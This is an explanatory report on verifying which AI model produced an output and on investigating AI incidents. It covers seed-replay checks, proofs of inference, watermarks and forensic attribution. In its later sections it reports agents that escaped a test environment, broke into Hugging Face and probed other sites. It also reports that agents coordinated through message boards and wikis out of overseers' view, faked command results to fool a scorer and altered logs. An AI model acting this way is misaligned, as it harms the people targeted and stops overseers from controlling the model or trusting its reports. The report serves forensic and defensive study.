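*Doomed from the Start* (2026) finds a larger gap in predicting which AI agents will fail at a task. With one small Qwen model on a shopping task, stopping runs predicted to fail gave savings of 41.6% with an activation probe and 9.9% with simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe did not improve the result. But the features were deliberately chosen to need little computation, and a language model reading the whole transcript might have narrowed the gap.

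Text can also show a disturbance without revealing its cause. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by replacing every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word while they were still writing. Each model's next words became less predictable on average. Most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, so a reader could see that something had gone wrong. But fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been replaced. When a model did comment on the odd word, it often attributed it to a typo, a joke of its own or the user's question.

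### What calm text can rule out

A complete transcript can show that a model expressed no distress. If it includes the model's actions, it can also show that the model didn't cheat or delete anything, but not that no internal state was making those actions more likely. The more often such a state would show in the text, the more strongly calm text counts as evidence against it.

Results from Ferrara's reader give a rough estimate of how strongly calm text counts against injected pain. Assuming the reader never detects pain or sadness in a normal reply, a reply in which it detects neither has a likelihood ratio against injected pain of about 1.4 for Llama (1/0.70), 3 for Qwen 32B (1/0.32) and 40 for Qwen 7B (1/0.025). Calm text is therefore almost no evidence against injected pain in Llama but fairly strong evidence in Qwen 7B. These ratios apply to the 1.5 dose and would probably be lower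 for a weaker state. None of these studies measures how often natural functional distress shows in text, so an investigator has no comparable figure for a real incident.

Calm text is even weaker evidence of a model's internal state if training has taught the model to sound calm, as Soligo and colleagues warned. Sofroniew and colleagues add that a model that learns to conceal emotion could become dishonest in other ways.

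## Provenance that needs the provider's help

Someone testing an endpoint from outside can usually show only that its replies are statistically consistent with the claimed model. A cooperating provider can supply stronger evidence, such as the random seed behind a reply or a cryptographic proof of the computation. It can also watermark the text, which helps trace copies found elsewhere.

### Token-DiFR: replaying the random draw

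A test that compares distributions has to accept any of the many replies a model could give. Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", removes most of this variation by having the provider and the verifier use the same sampling seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 98% of tokens then matched exactly in tests.

The method relies on how most modern serving software picks a token. Instead of drawing one random number per step, programs such as vLLM draw one for every token in the vocabulary. They add these numbers, called Gumbel noise, to the raw scores and choose the token with the highest total:

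total = zᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. This gives each token the same chance as the softmax formula does, but the seed now fixes all the noise in advance. The check has five steps:

1. The customer sends a prompt, a seed and the sampling settings, and the provider returns a reply.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the raw scores at every position, and this is often three to five times faster than generating the text.
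3. At each position, the verifier recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from that highest total. The difference is zero if the tokens match, and a cap stops one extreme value from dominating.
5. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set on honest runs.

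The table works through one token with invented numbers, at temperature 1. The prompt is "Tomorrow will be".

| Token | Raw score | Noise | Total | Difference if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 3.50 | 1.12 | 4.62 | 0 |
| sunny | 4.00 | 0.61 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| cold | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 2.32 |

The verifier expects "mild", but an honest provider could return "sunny" because the two totals are so close that a small rounding difference could reverse their order. If the provider's chips computed 4.01 for "sunny" and 3.49 for "mild", the totals would be 4.62 and 4.61, and the provider would return "sunny". Rounding couldn't plausibly explain "cold", but a different model, seed or temperature could.

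Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, at distinguishing 4-bit copies from copies run as claimed within 300 tokens. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, it generally needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit key-value cache. Small changes take longer to detect because more than 95% of tokens may still match.

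The method works less well when honest providers use different hardware. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers set the threshold using two types of graphics card, which widened the range of differences that counted as honest. The basic score could then no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and it could not detect a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both.

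A verifier must also decide which differences are acceptable. Hugging Face's software ran the same Qwen model but produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left that software out of their main set of honest configurations. A verifier who did the same would flag a provider for using it.

If no seed is available, the verifier can measure how improbable the reply is under the trusted copy. This test needs about 5 to 10 times as much text to detect problems such as quantization, and it is easy to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature to make its average probability look right, the test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

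The customer should choose the seed, since a provider that chose it afterwards could try several and report the most favourable one. At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so no seed is needed. The verifier needs the model's weights, so anyone can check an open model, but the developer of a closed model must run the check or trust someone else with the weights.

A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the provider has to send compressed activations with the reply. The activations show that the claimed model processed the reply, but not which model wrote it. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model and then run it through the expensive one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that providers would have no financial reason to do this, because they would still have to run the expensive model. But processing finished text is faster than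 generating it, so a provider might still save some money.

### What a proof of inference establishes

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a model's reply without having the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation was done correctly, which doesn't reveal the secret numbers used in it, in this case the model's weights.

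The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code tied to one exact set of weights. For each request, it produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply. The provider can't produce a valid proof for a reply from a cheaper model unless it breaks the cryptography or finds a flaw in the system.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the costs.

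| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary generation, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested |
| Sending a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

The proof also arrives well after the reply. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that one H100 graphics card takes nearly four minutes to prove a batch of 24 requests. Proving a single 1,024-token request by itself would take about a minute, at 17 tokens per second.

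This is still much faster than an earlier system that Karvonen and colleagues cite, which took 2,646 seconds (about 44 minutes) to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. FlashProve is faster partly because its work depends on the active parameters, not all 400 billion, and because it proves requests in batches after the text is finished.

A FlashProve customer has to trust the checking software instead of the provider's word. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound, meaning that a false claim shouldn't pass. It also wrote a verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The team also hasn't formally verified the program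 that produces the proofs. A bug in that program could leak information about the weights, though it shouldn't make a false proof pass.

The customer also needs to know which model the commitment refers to, because the proof shows only that a reply came from the committed weights, not that those weights are the advertised model. Anyone can compute the commitment for an open model from its published weights, but for a closed model the customer has to rely on the developer or on an evaluator who tested the model under the same commitment.

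FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens per request, so it isn't ready for most real conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, calls it "intermediate progress". Banasiak (2026), in *Koniec z udawaniem. Wykrywanie AI stanie się łatwiejsze*, reports that Anthropic had announced no plans to use it in Claude. Other groups are working on the same problem, including Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) in *DeepProve*.

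### Certificates from the hardware

A provider can also run the model on chips that sign a certificate, called an attestation, stating which code is running. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a customer can check the certificate before sending a prompt. An auditor can compare it with the published source code, and investigators can later consult certificates kept in public logs.

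This requires trusting the chip's maker and how it manages its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting about verifying AI systems, adds that such chips typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It also describes current versions as generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights occupy several terabytes. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing such a service in November, so adoption may still grow.

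### Watermarks in text

Proofs and certificates are of little use to an investigator who has only a copied text. A watermark remains in the copy because the choice of tokens encodes it.

Suppose the software favours a secret half of the vocabulary, so that 60% of a marked text's tokens come from that half. In unmarked text the share would be about 50%. With n tokens, g of them from the favoured half, the detector calculates

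z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

This is how many standard deviations the count lies above chance.

| Text | Favoured tokens | z | Unmarked texts scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 600 | 6.3 | Fewer than 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 tokens, half of them replaced in editing | 550 | 3.2 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 tokens | 30 | 1.4 | About 1 in 10 |

A long text can therefore keep its watermark through substantial editing, while a short one may not have a detectable watermark even before editing. Factual text is also hard to watermark, because when only one answer is correct, the software can't choose a different token without making a mistake.

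In August 2026, Anthropic said it would watermark Claude's text to comply with European Union transparency rules. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* describes the mark as a secret statistical pattern in word choices. It survives copying and some editing, but may fail on short or factual passages.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises a watermark at launch only for models released on or after 2 August 2026, and says that support for older models is in progress. Text from Claude Fable 5.2 should therefore carry the watermark, but text from Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, may not. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) made the change sound more complete than it was. The watermark does apply worldwide, including through the API and Claude Code, but some platforms or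 features may not support every type of mark. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that Claude didn't write a text.

An outsider may also have no way to check for a text watermark. Anthropic has promised to help third parties detect its marks. In October, though, Antipov found that Claude's public checking page handled images, video and audio but didn't read the text watermark (*Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя*, 2026).

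Releasing a model's weights weakens watermarking much more than editing the output does. Anyone who downloads the model can run it with ordinary sampling software, which doesn't add the watermark. A developer could try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but further training can weaken it.

A watermark can also appear in another model's writing, as the distillation experiment with the mixture-of-experts teacher showed. A positive result could therefore come from a model trained on Claude's output. The provider could check its records to see whether Claude produced the passage.

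Users have complained that watermarks make AI writing worse, but experts reject this, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

### Signed metadata

Files can carry a separate record of where they came from. Under the common C2PA standard, this record can list the program that created the file and any later edits. A cryptographic signature shows that the record belongs to that file and that nobody has secretly changed it. Anthropic plans to add signed metadata to files that Claude generates, where the file format supports it.

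A valid signature shows who vouched for the record but doesn't guarantee that everything in it is true. For example, a provider could secretly serve a cheaper model and sign a record naming the expensive one. Antipov also warns that C2PA isn't a "made by AI" label, since cameras and ordinary editing programs use it too.

Metadata is easy to lose because it isn't part of the text. Copying three paragraphs from a signed document into an email leaves the signature behind. So missing metadata is almost no evidence about the source, though a valid signature is strong evidence that the file came from the signer.

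### Choosing a method

| Method | Help needed from the provider | What a positive result shows | Cost | After someone copies the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fingerprint | None | The probable source | From a few cents | Works on long, lightly edited text |
| Token-DiFR | A shared seed and settings; access to weights if the model is closed | The reply fits the claimed model and settings | One extra pass by the verifier | Works with the exact text, prompt and seed |
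| Proof of inference | A commitment and a proof for each reply | The committed weights produced the reply | About 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time | Works with the exact text and the proof |
| Hardware certificate | Special chips and published code | A genuine chip ran the checked code | Special hardware | Works only if something links the text to the certificate |
| Text watermark | Changes to sampling, and a detector | The text probably came from the provider's models | Little extra computation | Usually survives in long text |
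| Signed metadata | A signature on each file | The signer vouched for this file's record | Little extra computation | Lost unless the file stays intact |

For a disputed email or article, only fingerprints and watermarks are likely to help. A customer checking an open model can use Token-DiFR today. Proofs are most useful when the weights are secret and the customer doesn't want to rely on the provider's word. None of these methods reveals who was operating an AI agent.

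### Is the deployed model the one that was evaluated?

A regulator learns little from safety tests if the developer later deploys a different model. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report notes that modifying a model may invalidate earlier evaluations, and considers checking for such changes achievable with current methods. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) had already proposed that developers prove their test results for a fixed set of weights. Users could then challenge later outputs to check that they came from the same weights. The paper demonstrated this on models no larger than small transformers.

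An evaluator could apply the same idea to a deployed chatbot in three steps:

1. **Before testing,** the developer commits to the weights. It also proves that the replies in the evaluation came from them, since it could otherwise commit to one model and let the evaluator test another.
2. **At release,** the developer publishes the same commitment and records the system prompt, settings and safety filters.
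3. **During deployment,** the evaluator collects replies as an ordinary customer, picks some at random and asks the developer to prove them. The developer doesn't know in advance which ones it will have to prove.

The third step is practical because the developer doesn't need to prove every reply. If proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of generating it, proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 7% to 9% to the GPU time spent on generation. If 1% of replies come from another model, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the share is 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%.

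Random checks could also miss a developer that gave a different model only to certain customers, unless the checks included those customers' conversations. The workshop discussed keeping secure and complete logs of inputs and outputs so that an inspector could pick which replies to recompute. Otherwise, a developer could leave out suspicious replies.

If a regulator or evaluator already has trusted access to the weights, Token-DiFR takes much less computation. It also checks the sampling settings. Karvonen and colleagues say it should catch problems like one of Anthropic's 2025 faults, which prevented Claude from choosing the most likely tokens. The provider would have to share its random seeds and keep enough information about each deployment to distinguish real changes from hardware noise.

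Matching weights don't mean that the whole product is the same. For example, checking only the weights would have missed Anthropic's spring 2026 changes to Claude Code. An evaluator who tested a model with its safety filters on should also confirm that those filters are running after release.

For closed models such as Claude and GPT, outsiders can't yet make most of these checks. They can record a fingerprint at the time of the evaluation and repeat the test later, using the change-detection methods described earlier. If the results differ, they have grounds to ask the developer what changed, but the test could miss a small fine-tune.

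## Investigating an incident

After a break-in, a fraud or a harmful automated decision, an investigator may need to find out which model acted, which running copy of it, and who was operating it. Fingerprints mostly help identify the model. Identifying the copy and the operator usually requires records that somebody else holds, and some of those disappear within hours.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a process for such cases, which runs from collecting and preserving evidence to analysing and reporting it. They call it a first scaffold and haven't evaluated it on a body of real investigations. For attribution, the work comes down to five steps:

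1. Preserve the logs, the settings and, if possible, the exact checkpoint.
2. List every source that could have produced the output, including people and unreleased models.
3. Collect evidence of different kinds, so that one mistake can't affect all of it.
4. Try to reproduce the behaviour with the preserved model and settings.
5. State the confidence separately for the model, the instance and the operator.

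### What to save first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems, and the table shows a condensed version of their collection order.

| Evidence | When it disappears | Who can usually save it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and other data in the chip's memory | Within or between requests | Whoever runs the model, if they prepared in advance |
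| The full input, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | With the request, unless someone logs it | The operator |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | At once, unless a capture is running | Whoever controls the network |
| Serving logs | At the end of the retention period | The operator or the provider |
| Searchable documents and the agent's memory | When a person or the agent changes them | The operator |
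| Weights and training data | Rarely | The developer |

The weights and training data last longest and often explain the most, but the victim is the party least likely to have them.

The investigator can find much more on a machine that runs an AI agent. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a language model. Its session transcripts record the messages, the tool calls and their results, and any change of model during a session. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it.

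When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts it before copying the disk could destroy evidence. Investigators can check the transcripts against the logs. If a tool call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

Preserving the model itself is harder, because a provider can update or retire it before the investigation begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between a behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. A proof of inference could establish the link to the weights. Without one, an outsider can save the replies with their timestamps and the reported model version, and immediately fingerprint the endpoint for later comparison.

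A provider that keeps the checkpoint and the full transcript can also recompute the activations and check, for example, whether a "desperate" reading rose before the model cheated.

### Rival explanations

An investigator who starts with one suspect will tend to find evidence that fits it. So the investigator should also consider other versions of the suspected model, models trained on its outputs, models missing from the reference library, people, and several models working together.

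Investigators need a separate list of possible causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's includes poisoned training data, malicious instructions hidden in a document, a corrupted document store, a model update and a substituted model. It also includes the possibility that the model did harm while working normally, without any attack.

In one hypothetical case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, documents and tool records, and finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider has access to the training data and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. A regulator has only the outputs, and the provider has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not whether the cause was the model or its inputs.

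### Why a match can still be probably wrong

Suppose an investigator can still question the endpoint that an attacker used, and it could equally well be running any of the 165 models in Bruckner's study. At the equal error rate of 7.3%, the true source matches 92.7% of the time. Each of the other 164 models has a 7.3% chance of matching, so about 12 of them match as well. The probability that any one matching model is the source is

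0.927 / (0.927 + 164 × 0.073) ≈ 0.07

A match still multiplies the odds by about 13, but they started at 1 to 164. The investigator could pick the closest match, which should do better than picking one at random, but the 7.3% figure doesn't show how much better.

Other evidence can change the result dramatically. The table assumes that every test has the same 7.3% error rates.

| Evidence | Probability that a matching model is the source |
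|---|---|
| One test, 165 candidates | 7% |
| One test, after account records leave five candidates | 76% |
| Two independent tests, 165 candidates | 50% |
| Three independent tests, 165 candidates | 93% |
| Two tests that share most of their errors, 165 candidates | 11% |

Account records help because they rule out most of the models that could match by accident, but they have to be complete. If there is a 20% chance that the source is not among the five remaining candidates, the 76% falls to 71%.

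The 50% for two tests comes from multiplying their likelihood ratios (12.7 × 12.7, or about 161), which is valid only if the tests make their mistakes independently. The last row assumes that, of the models that pass the first test, 60% of the wrong ones and 97% of the genuine ones also pass the second. The second test then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 (0.97/0.60), and the combined ratio is about 21. In that case, an investigator who multiplied the published figures would report 50% when the true probability was 11%.

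Two tests are likely to share errors if they measure the same habits. For example, a model trained on Claude's outputs might pass for Claude in both its writing style and its one-word answers. Parikh's check of the supposed Llama 4 Maverick endpoint was better in this respect because it combined one-word answers with token counts.

Investigators can measure how much the two tests' errors overlap by running both on the same impostors. With Bruckner's 27,060 impostor trials, two independent tests would both wrongly accept the impostor in about 144. If both did so in more than 1,000, the second test would add little.

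### Trying to reproduce the behaviour

Investigators can run the suspected model again to test whether it could have done what the log records. But Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run, even after holding constant everything they could control. When they asked it to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks.

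In one study, runs differed for three reasons: the model samples its tokens at random, the software assembles a slightly different input each time, and outside services return different responses. The model's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied, while configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts were the same in every run. An investigator should therefore expect only the configuration files, credentials and folder layouts to match exactly.

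Failing once to reproduce a behaviour is only weak evidence that the suspected model wasn't responsible. If a model shows a behaviour 10% of the time, ten attempts will all fail 35% of the time, and 30 attempts will all fail 4% of the time. Reproducing the behaviour can also be weak evidence, because other models might do the same thing, so it's more useful to test the other candidate models too. If the suspected model opened a forbidden file in 12 of 100 runs and another candidate did so in 3 of 100, the likelihood ratio would be about 4 in favour of the suspected model.

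These figures apply only if the investigator can recreate the original input, which is often impossible. OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the full input it sends to the model, and its memory files may have changed since the incident. The reasoning in its transcripts may also be incomplete, since providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even fully reconstructing the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation for what the agent did.

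### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were OpenAI's own and had escaped from ExploitGym, an internal test of whether models can exploit security flaws. The case is a good way to judge how useful fingerprints are, because Hugging Face had extensive logs and the agents' identity later became known.

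When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It could reconstruct the timeline and tell real damage from decoys. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company didn't know which model was behind the agents, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face.

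The two investigations connected on 20 July through three matches:

- **Credentials.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the break-in.
- **A server name.** The name of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **A storage account.** Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account.

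OpenAI treats the credential match as a sign of a possible connection, and the other two matches as further evidence for it. That caution was reasonable because some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used were already public, so a different attacker could have found them. But it would be hard to explain all three matches that way.

Willison, a software developer who built a timeline from a video about the incident, also writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. This adds little independent support if the video relies on OpenAI's account.

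None of this evidence was a behavioural fingerprint. A fingerprint would have had several problems:

- The main model was an unreleased research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, so no public reference library could have contained it.
- The log held commands and attack code, while most of the methods with good published accuracy work on prose or on answers to chosen questions.
- Even a correct answer of "an OpenAI model" would have suggested one of OpenAI's many customers as much as OpenAI itself.

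Hugging Face might also have had trouble asking a frontier model who wrote the commands, because commercial models' safety filters blocked its attempts to analyse the log. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead.

A fingerprint could still have been a useful lead. If the code had looked like GPT's, Hugging Face would have had a reason on 16 July to ask OpenAI to search its records, instead of waiting for OpenAI to find the connection. Even a modest chance that the fingerprint was right would have justified the request.

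### Which model and which agent

OpenAI's internal records showed that two models had taken part, the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Hugging Face couldn't have determined from its log. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then examined about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI provided. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, so an outsider who correctly identified it from a few commands would have named a minor participant.

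Tracing an action to one agent was harder still, because the agents shared tools and stolen credentials. An agent that used a credential wasn't necessarily the one that had stolen it. On 19 July, agents running a third model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain access to an OpenAI system. A shared credential can therefore link two events to the same group without showing that the same agent or model caused both.

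The transcripts also contained false evidence. In more than 7% of them, agents had made a command appear to return something it hadn't. The examples the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the fabrications were mostly meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Agents also altered some action logs, but the investigators saw no successful change to the records OpenAI used to produce the transcripts. Developers should keep at least one copy of their logs where agents can't write to it.

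The outside investigation covered only agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's own report. They also couldn't query the research prototype, so they couldn't try to reproduce its behaviour. OpenAI had moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage after the incident, which preserves the evidence but doesn't help outsiders without access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results.

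### What outsiders can establish from public data

Outsiders have sometimes identified the operator without its help. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by AI agents on little-used public wikis, most of them on one German-language site. The agents used the posts to share answers to web-research tasks, and they identified themselves as OpenAI's.

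Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) summarises the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI. Many agents had chosen names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of their edits to the main wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Neither fact is strong evidence by itself, since anyone can choose such a name or rent a server from Microsoft.

The wiki also began receiving visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI on 21 June. The agents stopped editing the next day, after being active on 26 of the previous 30 days. An impostor could have copied the names but would have struggled to arrange the visits and the sudden stop. The researchers concluded that OpenAI was probably running the agents internally, but called their analysis preliminary because they couldn't see the agents' reasoning. They also thought these were not the agents that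 attacked Hugging Face.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that OpenAI later confirmed the wiki agents were its own. They searched the public records of a web page scanning service for the same agents and found attempts to hack three data providers. They linked two of these attempts to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. They made no such direct link for the third, which targeted a University of New Mexico library, and were less confident about similar activity from November 2025.

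These three clues overlap. Any agents working on the same research questions would visit the same sites, and agents run by someone else could have learned the tactics from the public wiki. Thousands of similar requests to the scanning service dropped off sharply on the same day as the wiki posts, which is harder to explain away. On the day the findings came out, OpenAI acknowledged its involvement in intrusions into Australian government websites, which probably included one of the three targets.

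The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours examining the activity using only public data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, report evidence from archived web requests and scan records:

- Agents had reached test versions of several organisations' websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the team knew.
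- Agents had tried to open files that might contain private information. The team found no evidence that these attempts had succeeded.
- Agents had probed a wider set of sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic.

The team investigated what the agents had done and relied on earlier reports for their connection to OpenAI. Some data was missing from the public record or inaccessible, so the team couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive information. The affected organisations' server logs would be better evidence of what the agents obtained, and OpenAI's transcripts would be better evidence of which agents were responsible.

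### How often reports name a model

Most reports of AI-assisted hacking don't name a model. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026, and named a model for 119 of them (41%).

The database grades each incident by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI at all. It lists 146 as confirmed, based on evidence such as the model provider's records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model. In another 110, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as code or comments that a model appeared to have written. The remaining 33 are suspected cases.

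A "confirmed" grade applies to the use of AI, and the model's identity may be less certain. Some of the listed grounds can support both conclusions, since a provider can see which of its models an account used, and malware that calls a model normally has to specify which one. But a recording of a cloned voice may show that criminals used AI without showing whose. None of the grounds is a behavioural fingerprint of a particular model.

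The database counts only published reports, and 201 of its 289 incidents come from a single independent publisher, so the 41% also isn't the share of all attacks in which an investigator could name the model. Providers that investigate and report misuse of their own models will probably appear more often than those that don't, and an attacker who runs an open model privately leaves no provider records.

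### Tracing an agent to its owner

A victim can see what an agent does but not which account is paying for its model, and the vendor that can see the account may not know that anything has gone wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the agent's actions to the account with a "canary", a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and pass on to its model.

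1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places the canary where the agent will find it. It could be an unusual reference number in a reply to a scam message.
2. The agent sends the content to its model as part of the next request.
3. The authorised body gives the vendor the canary and a narrow time window.
4. The vendor searches its logs for the canary and finds the session and account.

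A random code can identify a session far more reliably than a fingerprint can identify a model. One of Chocron and colleagues' examples, RMA-7T4Q19, ends in six letters and digits, which allow about 2.2 billion combinations. Even if ten million requests in the time window each contained a random code in this format, the chance of an accidental match would be about 0.5%. The main risk is that the same code appears in someone else's session, for example if the victim pastes the scam conversation into a chatbot.

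A malicious operator could remove or rewrite such codes before they reach the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore build the canary from things the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so an operator who changes them also makes the agent worse at its job. They report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the operator doesn't try to evade them, and robust results with the task-based canaries when the operator does.

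The proposal asks quite a lot of vendors. They would have to:

- keep each request's input, output, time, session and account for a limited period
- check that whoever asks for a search has the authority and a legitimate reason
- limit the number of searches and keep a record of them for auditors
- keep each search secret from the account holder

Users would have to accept that vendors store and search their conversations, so the checks on who can request a search matter as much as the search technology.

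The method works only if the agent is still active and uses a vendor's model. Chocron and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the gap they want to close, but a canary might not have worked there. Hugging Face would have had to place one during an attack that lasted about three days, then guess which vendor to ask. A fingerprint could have helped with that guess. OpenAI would have had to search the records of its internal research as well as those of its customers.

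Even a successful search leads only to an account, and the account holder may be another victim. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes cases of "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen access to hosted models.

### What courts and regulators require

No court or regulator appears to have set a specific standard for identifying which model produced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that the field lacks agreed evidential standards, and that findings based only on a model's outputs are the hardest to get admitted in court.

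General rules on expert evidence still apply. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, US federal judges should consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether it has a known error rate, and whether experts generally accept it. A model fingerprint test with a published error rate could meet part of this standard. But the other side could reasonably object that the rate was measured with different system prompts, servers or model versions, since changing any of these has caused large drops in accuracy. An expert witness would do better to remeasure the error rate under the conditions of the case.

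The European Union's AI Act covers record-keeping more fully than how to interpret the records. Systems it classes as high-risk must automatically keep logs that let investigators reconstruct how the system functioned. Companies must retain those logs and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties, which take effect in stages, should make logs more likely to exist, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the Act doesn't define a way to prove which model version was running.

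No matter who receives it, the report should give a separate conclusion for each level, because the evidence for one level may be much stronger than for another. The table shows what an investigator could reasonably have written at three points in the Hugging Face case.

| | 16 July, from Hugging Face's log | 20 July, after the investigations connected | Late August, after the transcript review |
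|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unknown | Probably one or more OpenAI models | Mainly an unreleased research model, with about 5% of the activity from GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Instance | Unknown | Probably agents in ExploitGym runs | Individual agents for some key steps |
| Operator | Unknown | Very probably OpenAI | OpenAI, by its own account |
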